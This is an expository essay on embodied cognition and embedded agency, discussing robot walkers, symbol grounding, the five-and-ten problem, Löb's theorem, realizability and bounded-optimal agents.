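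Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested one version of the effect in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. Participants held down a button while they listened to a sentence such as "Art handed you the pen" or "You handed Art the pen". If the sentence made sense, they released the button and pressed one of two keys, one nearer the body and one farther away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was the time until they released the button. Before collecting data, the researchers published their analysis plan and said they would treat any effect below 2.5% as negligible.

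They analysed 1,278 participants. These are the average times to lift-off, in milliseconds, in the 12 laboratories with native speakers of English:

| | Answer towards the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes action towards the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes action away from the body | 1,941 | 1,942 |

Matching directions made responses one millisecond faster in the first row and one millisecond slower in the second, so the average effect was zero. Using their statistical model, the researchers estimated that it was within about half a percent of zero either way. The other six laboratories tested fluent non-native speakers and also found no effect, though the researchers discarded many more sentences from those laboratories because of errors. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

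Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines this experiment and casts doubt on similar ones, but does not bear on the brain-imaging studies or behavioural studies with quite different methods. That seems fair, though Cacioppo's and Chen and Bargh's studies also pair a judgement with an arm movement, so it would be unwise to put much weight on either without a comparable test.

Even a perfectly reliable compatibility effect would have been evidence only of a causal link between the body and thought. Robbins and Aydede make the same point about the other two studies, and add that causal dependence is easy to find. All three experiments test whether changing one thing changes another, and people can expect that it will whether or not they think the body is part of thought. The failed replication therefore removes a reason to believe the weaker claim that the body affects thought,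 but doesn't refute the claim that the body is part of it.

### Machines that walk by themselves

The claim that a body can replace computation has better evidence, because engineers can build the body without the computer. In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer began studying passive-dynamic walkers, machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or controller. Toys had waddled down slopes this way since at least 1888. McGeer's machine had knees and walked much more like a person, but it needed four legs, in two pairs, to keep it from falling sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first with knees and only two legs. In these machines, gravity supplies the energy lost each time a foot hits the ground, and the lengths, weights and joints of the legs determine the gait.

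On level ground, something else has to supply the energy. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that add a little power to a passive design. The Cornell University robot has no hip motor and only latches at its knees. When a switch detects that one foot is about to land, the controller releases a spring that pushes off from the other ankle, and a small motor rewinds the spring between steps. Its control program is 68 lines long. Honda's ASIMO, which Hutter imagined under the control of AIXI, worked in the conventional way, with a computer monitoring and controlling every joint angle at all times.

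To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers divide the energy used by the weight carried and the distance covered:

$$\text{cost of transport} = \frac{\text{energy used}}{\text{weight} \times \text{distance}}$$

The Cornell robot weighs about 125 newtons, uses 11 watts and walks at 0.4 metres per second, so its energy use per unit of weight and distance is 11 ÷ (125 × 0.4), or roughly 0.2. Walking one metre therefore takes about as much energy as lifting the robot 20 centimetres. Collins and colleagues also calculated a second figure that counts only the mechanical work that the motors or muscles do.

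| | Cost of transport, all energy | Cost of transport, mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least about 0.02 |
| ASIMO | 3.2 | 1.6 |

People usually quote the factor of 16 between the Cornell robot and ASIMO. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, estimated ASIMO's figure from its weight, battery capacity, speed and reported walking time. The Delft and MIT robots, which are also based on passive walkers, used more energy in total than ASIMO. The Delft robot ran on compressed gas and lost most of the energy in reducing the pressure, and the MIT robot was a light, slow machine carrying a powerful computer. The column for mechanical work is the better guide to what the legs contribute, and in that column the Cornell, Delft and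 MIT robots are all far below ASIMO.

The MIT robot carried its computer because it was learning to walk. It could already walk down a slope with all its motor commands set to zero, so it had to learn only the corrections that would keep it walking on flat ground. It typically found good values for the 35 adjustable numbers in its policy in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, and did all of this learning on the physical robot. Earlier attempts to learn two-legged walking had needed either a prohibitive number of trials in simulation or ready-made movements to start from.

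The Cornell robot saved energy, but it could only walk forwards, broke roughly one part per day of testing, and at its best got going in about 30% of attempts. ASIMO could turn, climb stairs and shake hands. Bhounsule (2017), in *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, concludes that robots like Cornell's are efficient but have shown limited stability, robustness and versatility. A robot can combine heavier control with better efficiency to some extent. Reher (2016) reports that the humanoid DURUS, whose mechanics and controller were designed together, walked for almost five hours in a day with a cost of transport of 1.61, about half of ASIMO's.

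All of this is consistent with the standard picture. If the legs are part of the environment, good legs make that environment easy enough for a very simple policy to succeed. But a theorist who looked only at the policy would badly misjudge why the robot walks.

Tim van Gelder tried to extend mechanical explanations from walking to thinking, using the governor of a steam engine as his example. As the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning weights rise and close the steam valve. This keeps the speed steady without any calculation, and van Gelder suggested that the mind is more like a governor than a computer. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied that some kinds of thinking are "representation-hungry", such as thinking about unicorns, or about what would happen if one sawed through a tree from the other side. Neither the unicorn nor the falling tree is present to physically affect the thinker,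 so it is hard to see how mechanics could explain such thoughts.

### What "chair" means

A 1 in the vacuum cleaner's bumper register means "something is in front" to the designer. The symbol-grounding problem is to explain how a symbol could mean something to the agent that uses it. A dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because it defines each symbol with other symbols.

Robbins and Aydede quote Michael Anderson's 2003 example of the word "chair". According to Anderson, an agent that grounds the word has to detect chairs reliably and react to them appropriately. It must also know what sitting is and be able to see which things would allow it, including things that nobody would call a chair. People normally learn this by mastering sitting itself, along with walking, standing up and sitting down. A hiker who sits on a tree stump is using that skill. A robot vacuum cleaner that encountered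 the same chair every day would learn something else, perhaps that its legs are four thin obstacles to clean between.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson had earlier argued more broadly that people understand unfamiliar things through familiar ones, as when a parent explains an election as a race. This process has to start somewhere, and they argued that it starts with bodily experience. They held that the concept "up" comes from having a body that stands upright, and that a spherical creature would be unable to form some human concepts. The claim about spherical creatures is speculative because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there are none to test.

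A more serious difficulty is that a concept is different from the things people associate with it. "Bachelor" means an unmarried man. Many people also picture someone young who goes to a lot of parties, but a person without that picture would still know what a bachelor is. Knowing how to lower oneself into a chair may likewise be only something people associate with chairs. Someone paralysed from birth has never sat down unaided, yet it would be absurd to say that they don't know what a chair is. Anderson could answer that other skills take the place of sitting, but then the link between the concept and any particular skill is quite loose.

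### The argument that AI needs a body

Grounding is the basis of the most direct argument that an intelligent machine must have a body. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An intelligent machine has thoughts about things, so its symbols must mean something to the machine itself.
2. A symbol means something to an agent only if the agent can perceive what it stands for and act on it in suitable ways.
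3. Perceiving and acting require a body.
4. Therefore a machine without a body cannot be intelligent.

Someone can accept all four steps of the argument without believing that the body is part of thought. *Embodied AI as Science* describes one such position, robotic functionalism, in which a body connects a machine's symbols to the world while its thinking remains ordinary computation.

Step 3 may be the weakest premise, although it looks like the safest. A coding agent can open, run, break and repair a file, and it can recognize that something with an unusual name will work as a configuration file. By Anderson's standard, it has grounded the word "file" rather well, although it has no body in any ordinary sense. If reading and editing files count as perceiving and acting, step 3 is false. If only physical perception and action count, the argument needs a reason why a skill with chairs can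 give meaning to a symbol and a skill with files can't. Without one, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that a machine needs some practical contact with whatever it thinks about.

Mathematics is a difficult case even for the narrower conclusion. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the year's results from language models. One is a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The other is progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The systems behind such results have no bodies, and even a system with a body could not see or touch a prime number.

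A defender of the argument can respond in two ways. They can say that the symbols in these proofs mean nothing to the system, which only manipulates them correctly. In that case, a system can make progress on questions that defeated mathematicians for generations without having meaningful thoughts, and we cannot use step 1 to judge what machines can do. Or they can accept that the symbols mean something to the system, but then they must either drop step 2 or count writing a proof as a way of acting on numbers. Either way, some of the most demanding intellectual work did not require a body. Embodied theories already had trouble with abstract concepts such as justice, and mathematics has made the problem much harder to ignore.

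### Where bodiless systems fail

If lacking a body matters at all, it should matter for seeing and handling physical things. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols.

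The 73% is a share of the mistakes, not the rate at which models misread pictures. The questions also don't fairly represent everyday seeing, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But other tests also show this weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), for example, has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and it found consistent failures. According to its introduction, models can answer some questions in older visual tests partly from their knowledge of language, which would have made their vision seem better than it was.

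A camera on a wall can see without having a body, so poor vision alone does not show that a body is missing. The psychologist J. J. Gibson suggested a possible connection between vision and having a body. He held that animals perceive shapes by moving. As a person walks round a square, the light from its edges changes differently from the light from a diamond, and this pattern of change, which a still picture lacks, reveals the shape.

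*TuringSpace* (2026) comes close to testing this, because its models act on three-dimensional scenes on a screen and can look at the results. Misreading the picture accounted for 57.1% of failures, while errors in acting accounted for only 7.4%. The most common mistake for every model was misjudging depth. Misreading still caused 48 of 63 failures on tasks in which a model could see the effects of its actions and adjust.

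So a model doesn't automatically learn to see just because it can act and observe the results. Gibson's supporters can fairly object that clicking on a scene is not the same as walking around it. But perception varied a good deal among models that all lacked bodies. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and misreading accounted for 39 of Argon's 56 extra failures. Something other than a body made that difference, and it may continue to do so.

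A vision-language-action model, such as Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. This reverses Anderson's order, since the model can produce sentences about chairs before it has moved anything.

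The extra training is good evidence for a modest version of the embodied view. Recordings of robots are slow and expensive to collect, and developers would hardly bother if text taught a machine how hard to grip a cup. But any theory would lead us to expect that learning a physical skill takes physical data. If the stronger argument is right, learning to grip cups should also improve a model's understanding of "cup" when it reads, and a robot's skill at gripping does not confirm that.

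### Borrowed bodies

A theorist of embodied cognition can reply that language models do depend on human bodies, because they learn from text by people who have sat on chairs, burned their fingers and carried shopping upstairs. When a model writes sensibly about chairs, it is using what those people learned by sitting. The reply also fits the pattern of models' successes and failures rather well, since mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters in a proof, but people rarely write down how far away a mug is.

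This reply is a reasonable account of where much of the models' knowledge comes from, but it gives up the main point of the argument that AI needs a body. Anderson required the agent itself to have the skill. If a machine can learn the meaning of "chair" from other people's descriptions, it doesn't need a body as long as somebody once had one. The people's bodies are like the oven, because they were needed to produce the text but are not part of the system that learned from it. The reply also doesn't explain where all of a system's knowledge comes from, since a system that practises with a proof checker can learn from attempts that no person wrote.

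### Which body, and which details

Embodied cognition assumes that an agent has a body, living or robotic, and that the physical details of that body matter. The walkers are the clearest case. The Cornell team tried feet with various curves and stiffnesses, and only one version walked, but a description of the robot's policy would leave out the feet.

Lawrence Shapiro has pointed out that this assumption conflicts with a popular argument that the mind extends beyond the brain. The argument is that the job a process does matters, not what it is made of, so the process could take place outside the head. But if only the job matters, any hardware that did the same job would do, and having a body would not be special. Anyone who claims that the body matters has to show that its particular shape and materials make a difference, as the Cornell team did with the feet.

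It is unclear what would count as the body of a language model in a data centre. The model runs on physical processors, but engineers can move it to other machines and it will do much the same things. We can learn little about such a system from the claims of embodied cognition, except what it lacks.

They also don't require an agent that does have a body to know much about itself. The Cornell robot needed the curve of its feet to walk without falling over, but its 68 lines of code contain no description of its feet.

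## Embedded agency: an agent inside the world it reasons about

Embedded agents, unlike the Cornell robot, have to reason about themselves, because they are part of the world they want to predict and change. According to LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work appeared, embedded agency is not a fully formalized research agenda. Demski and Garrabrant wrote the standard account at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

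### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei, the video-game player who stands in for AIXI, treats a game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can therefore compare the possible sequences of presses and pick the best.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who can act on his universe from outside and see what happens, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Emmy has no function that takes her actions as input. Her environment contains her, and the action she will take is one more fact about it. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what makes that action better than the ones she never takes.

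Being inside the world gives Emmy four features that Alexei lacks, and each one causes trouble for a standard tool.

| Emmy's feature | Why it follows from being inside | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| She has no well-defined input and output channels | The world can affect her without going through her senses, and she affects it in ways she didn't select as actions | Treating reward as a function of the action |
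| She is smaller than her environment | She is one part of it | Learning by starting with every possible world and ruling some out |
| She can reason about herself and change herself | She is one of the things she can study and alter | Planning that takes her own later choices for granted |
| She is made of the same parts as everything else | No special material is set aside for agents | Treating the agent as a single, indivisible chooser |

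The features overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to rearrange. An environment much larger than Emmy may also contain copies of her, which would make it hard to say which actions are hers.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which the missing channels matter. An agent faces a box containing ten prizes. It can take one prize in the normal way, or run a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

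Computation produces heat, so the agent's reward depends on how it reached its decision as well as on what it decided. If it overheats while looking for a way into the box, it gets no reward, whatever it does next. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can't include this game, because in that measure only the agent's actions affect the environment. A modeller could add temperature as an extra output, but the agent doesn't choose its temperature as it chooses an action, because the heat is a side effect of computing the choice.

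### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill from a table. Alexei would work out the result of each choice and take the ten. The problem is surprisingly hard for an agent that knows too much about itself.

A common way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes it. Let $A$ be the bill the agent takes and $U$ the money it ends up with. The probability of getting ten dollars by taking the ten is then

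$$P(U=10 \mid A=10) = \frac{P(U=10 \text{ and } A=10)}{P(A=10)}$$

Suppose the agent already knows that it will take the five. Then $P(A=10)$ is zero, the top of the fraction is also zero, and the result is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent therefore has no value for the ten to compare with the five. This is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A program's output is a logical truth about that program, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code knows its action in advance.

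An agent could use proofs instead of probabilities, and then it never has to divide by anything. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with two short programs, one for the agent and one for the universe:

```
Agent A:
    For a long time, look for a proof of any sentence like
        "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
    If one turns up with x larger than y, take 5.
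    Otherwise, take 10.
```

Universe U:
    If A = 10, pay 10.
    If A = 5, pay 5.
```

The two programs can refer to each other's code through quining, a technique that lets a program contain a description of its own text. If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the five. This is surprising because the five pays less, so it seems that the agent should never find a proof favouring it and should end up with the ten.

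The explanation depends on a sentence $P$: "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it counts as true whenever its first part is false.

| What the agent does | "If A = 5 then U = 5" | "If A = 10 then U = 0" | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the five, gets 5 | True | True, because A is not 10 | True |
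| Takes the ten, gets 10 | True, because A is not 5 | False | False |

So $P$ is true if the agent takes the five and false if it takes the ten. The rest of the argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", it is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, if a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$. The argument has five steps:

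1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it. In $P$, $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0, so the agent takes the five.
2. If the agent takes the five, $P$ is true, as the table shows.
3. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. Anyone can work this out by reading the two programs, and the agent's own logic can prove it too.
4. By Löb's theorem, $P$ therefore has a proof.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

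Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though everything in it is true. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, and so is "if it takes the ten, it gets a million". The agent's mistake is to use such a sentence to predict what would happen if it took the ten. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent makes the sentence true by acting on it.

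### Attempts to repair it

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly unfair, because the program treats the two bills differently. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each bill leads to and take the bill with the better outcome. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten in this universe, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If someone replaces the universe with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof is again spurious.

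A commenter on *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* suggested using a weaker logic, in which a false statement does not imply everything. That might block step 2, but the agent would still need a way to work out what would happen if it took the ten, and a weaker logic doesn't provide one.

Another idea is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but it can produce strange forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would probably do other harmful things as well. It therefore concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left, without having learned anything about the path on the right.

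The agent might instead force itself to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This works better, but it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and might not think it worth punishing. But if the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made a habit of it, it would never get the job. The same difficulty arises whenever something predicts or resembles the agent, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent plays against a copy of itself.

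An outsider can easily see that the agent should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because whoever writes down the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An outsider can replace the agent's program with one that simply takes the ten and see that it gets ten dollars. The agent can't do this from inside, because it can't observe how the universe would respond to a different agent.

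### Why the world does not fit in the agent's head

Alexei keeps every possible game in his head, but Emmy can't do the same with possible worlds. The simplest argument is that a complete model of her world would have to cover Emmy, the model in her head and everything else, so it would have to be bigger than she is.

That argument overlooks quines, which readers of the full-text version raised as a counterexample. A program can contain an exact description of itself, as the two programs above do. A short description can also specify something enormous. Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe, yet be able to work out only a little of what follows from them.

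Soares has a better argument, based on computing time. AIXI needs unlimited time, so suppose the vacuum cleaner runs a cut-down version that considers only 1,000 programs as candidates for its world and allows each a million steps between one observation and the next. Running them all could take the robot a billion steps. But the robot is part of the world, so any program that generates the world must carry out those billion steps too, and none of the candidates can run that long. The robot therefore assigns zero probability to every world that contains it. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the robot's own computation grows as well.

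This matters because many results about learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses an agent considers. One important result survives without it. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's mixture of hypotheses, $w(\nu)$ the starting weight of a hypothesis $\nu$, and $e$ everything the agent has observed. Then

$$-\log_2 \xi(e) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(e) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

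An agent or a hypothesis incurs one bit of surprise each time it assigns a probability of one half to something that then happens. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the agent's total surprise over its life is at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis's. AIXI therefore predicts nearly as well as any computable method, even in a world that no computer could simulate.

But matching the best available hypothesis doesn't help much if all the hypotheses are bad. Suppose the vacuum cleaner considers only two, that its wheels slip on a quarter of its moves or on three quarters. In fact they slip on half. Each slip multiplies the odds in favour of "three quarters" by 3, and each move without a slip divides them by 3. Sooner or later, slips will outnumber moves without a slip by six, and the robot will favour "three quarters" by 729 to 1. Later, moves without a slip will outnumber slips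 by six, and it will favour "a quarter" by 729 to 1. If the robot ran for ever, it would never stop switching between the two. Whenever it was nearly sure of either hypothesis, it would be badly wrong about the chance of a slip.

Demski and Garrabrant list this endless switching among the problems that can arise without realizability. An agent's estimates of averages and hidden quantities can also be badly wrong, and it may fail to identify what causes what. The existing results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realizability, and it is unknown whether AIXI would act well without it.

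An agent may also be unable to model its world accurately because the world changes in response to the model. Suppose someone has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Any map this person draws will be wrong. Rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other are in a similar position. Game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth". The assumption is usually just unrealistic for a single learner, but in games it can contradict itself.

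An agent with the right hypothesis may still be unable to use it. Bayesian learning gives a hypothesis credit according to the probability it assigned to each observation. If the agent hasn't had time to work out what the hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how much credit to give. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it because the theory assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

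### Trusting a successor, and one's own parts

An agent that can change itself has to decide which changes to accept. AIXI's formula includes the assumption that the agent will still be maximizing reward in every later cycle. Emmy can't assume this, because her future self is another part of the environment. Keeping her own goals over time is therefore much the same problem as building a successor that shares them. The successor should also know more than she does, since otherwise there would be little reason to build it, so she has to trust it without knowing exactly what it will do.

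Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that rewrites itself only if it can prove that the result will do at least as well as a safe fallback. If the new version will follow the same rule, the agent has to assume that whatever the new version proves is true before it can approve the rewrite. If both versions use the same logical system, the agent is assuming that whatever its own system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that assumes this about all statements can prove all statements, so the agent could justify any change. If it uses a standard system without the assumption, it can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

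Too much trust can also lead an agent to put off a task forever. Suppose the agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that someone eventually will, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

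Fallenstein and Soares discuss some partial solutions. In one, each version of the agent uses a slightly weaker logical system than the version before it. An agent that starts at level seven can approve a successor at level six, but after seven rewrites no lower level is left. Another allows any number of rewrites, but only when the agent's goal is one it can check up to any given time, such as not having destroyed the world so far.

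An agent also has to trust its own parts. An agent that builds houses might set up a subsystem to design the stairs, but a subsystem whose only goal is good stairs could spoil the house. Giving it the agent's whole goal would amount to putting a second house-builder inside the first. Conflicts can also arise by accident, when an agent searches a large range of programs for one that performs well and finds one with a different goal. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected animals for reproducing and produced people who want many other things.

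Testing gives limited protection against such programs. A program that is supposed to print only 1s may do so for a very long time and then print a 0. To rule this out by watching the program, one would have to wait for a time that grows faster with the program's length than any computable function.

### How much of this comes from being inside

Unlike AIXI, which is outside its world and has unlimited computing power, Emmy is inside hers and has limited power. Because the two agents differ in both ways, comparing them doesn't show which difference causes which problem.

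The robot with slipping wheels had trouble because nobody had given it the right hypothesis. A player outside a game who could remember only two possible games might go wrong in the same way. Being inside the world makes the problem much harder to fix. A programmer can give the outside player a third hypothesis, but Soares's robot leaves its own world out of its hypotheses however high its limits are set. Accidental conflicts among subsystems don't depend on being inside either. A program that searches for good chess strategies might find one with its own goal, even though the program is outside the game.

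A reader of the full-text version made a similar objection about what Demski and Garrabrant call ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that the concepts in its goal do not match the world. In Soares's example, a designer wants an agent to make diamonds, and defines diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The agent then learns that the world runs on quantum mechanics, in which "atom" is only a rough description, and has to work out what in its new model counts as a diamond. The reader pointed out that an agent outside its environment could have the same trouble. Soares's discussion supports this, because it raises the problem for the kind of hypotheses AIXI uses, in which the boundary between agent and environment is perfectly sharp.

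Demski and Garrabrant trace these crises to the world being bigger than the agent. That difference in size makes the problem worse, but it isn't the source. Emmy can't think about everything in terms of particles, so she needs simpler models with tables and chairs in them, and the things people value appear only in those models. This explains why a limited agent's concepts so often fail to match the world. Alexei has a complete model of every game, but he would still need someone to tell him what counts as a diamond in each one.

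The five-and-ten problem is different. Even if an outside agent knew it was going to take the five, it could still put "ten" into the universe program and read off the result, but Emmy has no separate program to put it into. Being inside the world isn't enough to cause the problem, though. The Cornell robot is as much a part of the world as Emmy is, and it never has this kind of problem because it doesn't reason about itself.

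Even the claim that AIXI would fail inside the world is less certain than it seems. Wyeth and Hutter looked for a solid formal proof and found none, and their own investigation produced both positive and negative results.

### Whether anyone needs the theory

People easily take the ten dollars, which may suggest that the problem is an artefact of formal logic. Demski and Garrabrant answer that people can have the same strange thoughts without being harmed by them. Someone who is certain of taking the ten, and tries to imagine taking the five, may think "I'd have to be blind!" This absurd forecast is about the worse option, so the person still takes the ten, whereas the formal agent's absurd forecast is about the better option. People rarely seem to end up in that position, while formal reasoners keep doing so, which suggests to Demski and Garrabrant that people are doing something nobody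 has yet formalised.

That is a good reason to be curious, but it doesn't show that anyone building a machine will run into the problem, and Demski and Garrabrant don't claim it does. They worry that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is, and that developers who still had those concepts while building very powerful systems would be in a bad position. They say they are not imagining real systems that are "bad at counterfactuals", or future AI written in formal logic. Developers have since built systems that prove major theorems without anyone settling the five-and-ten problem, so a capable machine evidently doesn't need the theory first. Demski and Garrabrant had already noted that evolution produced human brains without one. Their claim that the theory would help people understand such machines, and justify confidence in them, is harder to test.

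Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because embedded agents face problems "different in kind" from the one it solves. This answers the objection that a theory of ideal agents only has to be approximately right, so engineers could keep AIXI as the ideal and build machines that come as close to it as they can. In Soares's box of prizes, for example, an agent that tried to get closer to AIXI by computing for longer would get hotter and could lose all ten prizes. Demski and Garrabrant are happy to use models that nobody could run. They compare themselves to a theorist arguing with a programmer who complains that an abstract model is too slow. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help us understand something that also matters for programs people do want to run.

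The blogger nostalgebraist goes further in *When does rationality as search have nontrivial implications* (2018), doubting that any theory of this general type could be useful to an embedded agent. Theories of ideal rationality tend to describe a judge who looks at all the strategies an agent could carry out and picks the best. A real agent is just one of those strategies. Any comparing or averaging it has the resources to do is already part of its strategy, so the ideal theory adds only the comparing and averaging that it can't do. One could call a strong chess player an approximation to "ask every possible player, and trust the ones with the best results", but that wouldn't explain how the player finds good moves. The blogger also notes that nobody derived neural networks from Bayesian first principles.

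A reply to the post defends Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. Its mixture belongs to the same mathematical class as the predictors it averages, so it isn't a judge from outside that class. But the reply concedes that Solomonoff induction still fails as a theory of embedded agency. The objection is strong against Demski and Garrabrant's hope for foundations as solid as those that Bayesian theory gives to agents like Alexei, but weaker against the individual puzzles. The agent in the five-and-ten problem still takes the five, even though it is only a few lines of code and includes no ideal judge.

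### What it takes to be embedded

All of these problems can arise even if Emmy has no body. When a translator asked what "embedded" meant, someone replied in the comments on the full-text version that it means one physical object is inside another, as a graphics chip is inside a laptop. By that definition, any agent that runs on physical hardware is embedded. A theorem-proving program on a server has no limbs or camera, but its processor gives off heat and other software can overwrite its memory.

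A precise mathematical theory of embedded agency would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given agent. Soares reports that it has been difficult to formalize intuitions about what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm.

Embedded agency doesn't require changing surroundings either. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's difficulty comes entirely from what it can prove about its own code. It receives no observations and makes one choice, in a universe that only pays out the money, so it isn't situated under Kaelbling's definition or Brooks's. It also has no body to shape its thinking.

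## Mathematical models of agents that are part of their environment

AIXI assumes that computing takes no time, that nothing can change the agent's code, that the environment contains nothing as powerful as the agent, and that the agent's actions are free choices, exempt from the laws that produce its observations. Several mathematical models each drop only one or two of these dualistic assumptions, which helps to separate the problems that arise because Emmy differs from AIXI.

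### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality, the oldest of these models, drops the assumption that computing takes no time. Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the example of a personal computer playing tournament chess. A perfectly rational player makes the best move every time, but no program on that computer can do so. A program that searched every line of play to the end would lose on time long before it finished.

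Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best actions:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average score program $l$ gets on that machine in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one has the highest expected score at chess. Any such program is bounded-optimal, even if it often misses the best move.

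Their main example is a machine that reads the address on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three methods of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average if they finish. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. The slowest method gives the best answers but has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so by itself it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The five-second method finishes in time half the time and scores 0.25. Running the two-second method before the five-second one provides a fallback but delays the better answer, and the average score is again 0.25. No other sequence does better. If the next letter always arrived after exactly ten seconds, the slowest method would be best.

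The sorting machine's designer does this arithmetic, so the machine doesn't have to. This partly answers nostalgebraist's objection that ideal theories add only the comparisons a real agent can't make, because someone else can make those comparisons beforehand, at least for a machine as simple as this one.

But the agent is still outside its environment. It affects the environment only through its actions, and its computation matters only because the environment keeps changing while it computes. Soares's box of prizes, which destroys its contents if the agent overheats, doesn't fit the model because heat is not one of the agent's actions. The environment also can't alter the agent's program.

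### Code that the environment can rewrite

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring dropped the assumption that the agent's code is safe from changes by the environment. They put the agent's code and memory in the environment and called this space embedding. At each step, the agent's current policy produces an action and proposes a policy to run next, which may be the same one. The environment takes both and returns the policy that the agent will actually run.

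If nothing interferes, the agent's next policy is the one it proposed. But if the agent is a vacuum cleaner, its manufacturer might install an update overnight, or a fall downstairs might corrupt its memory. Unlike AIXI, a space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code, and take this into account. It doesn't need a separate channel for observations, because the environment can write any information directly into its next policy.

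If an environment can read an agent's code, its rewards can depend on that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

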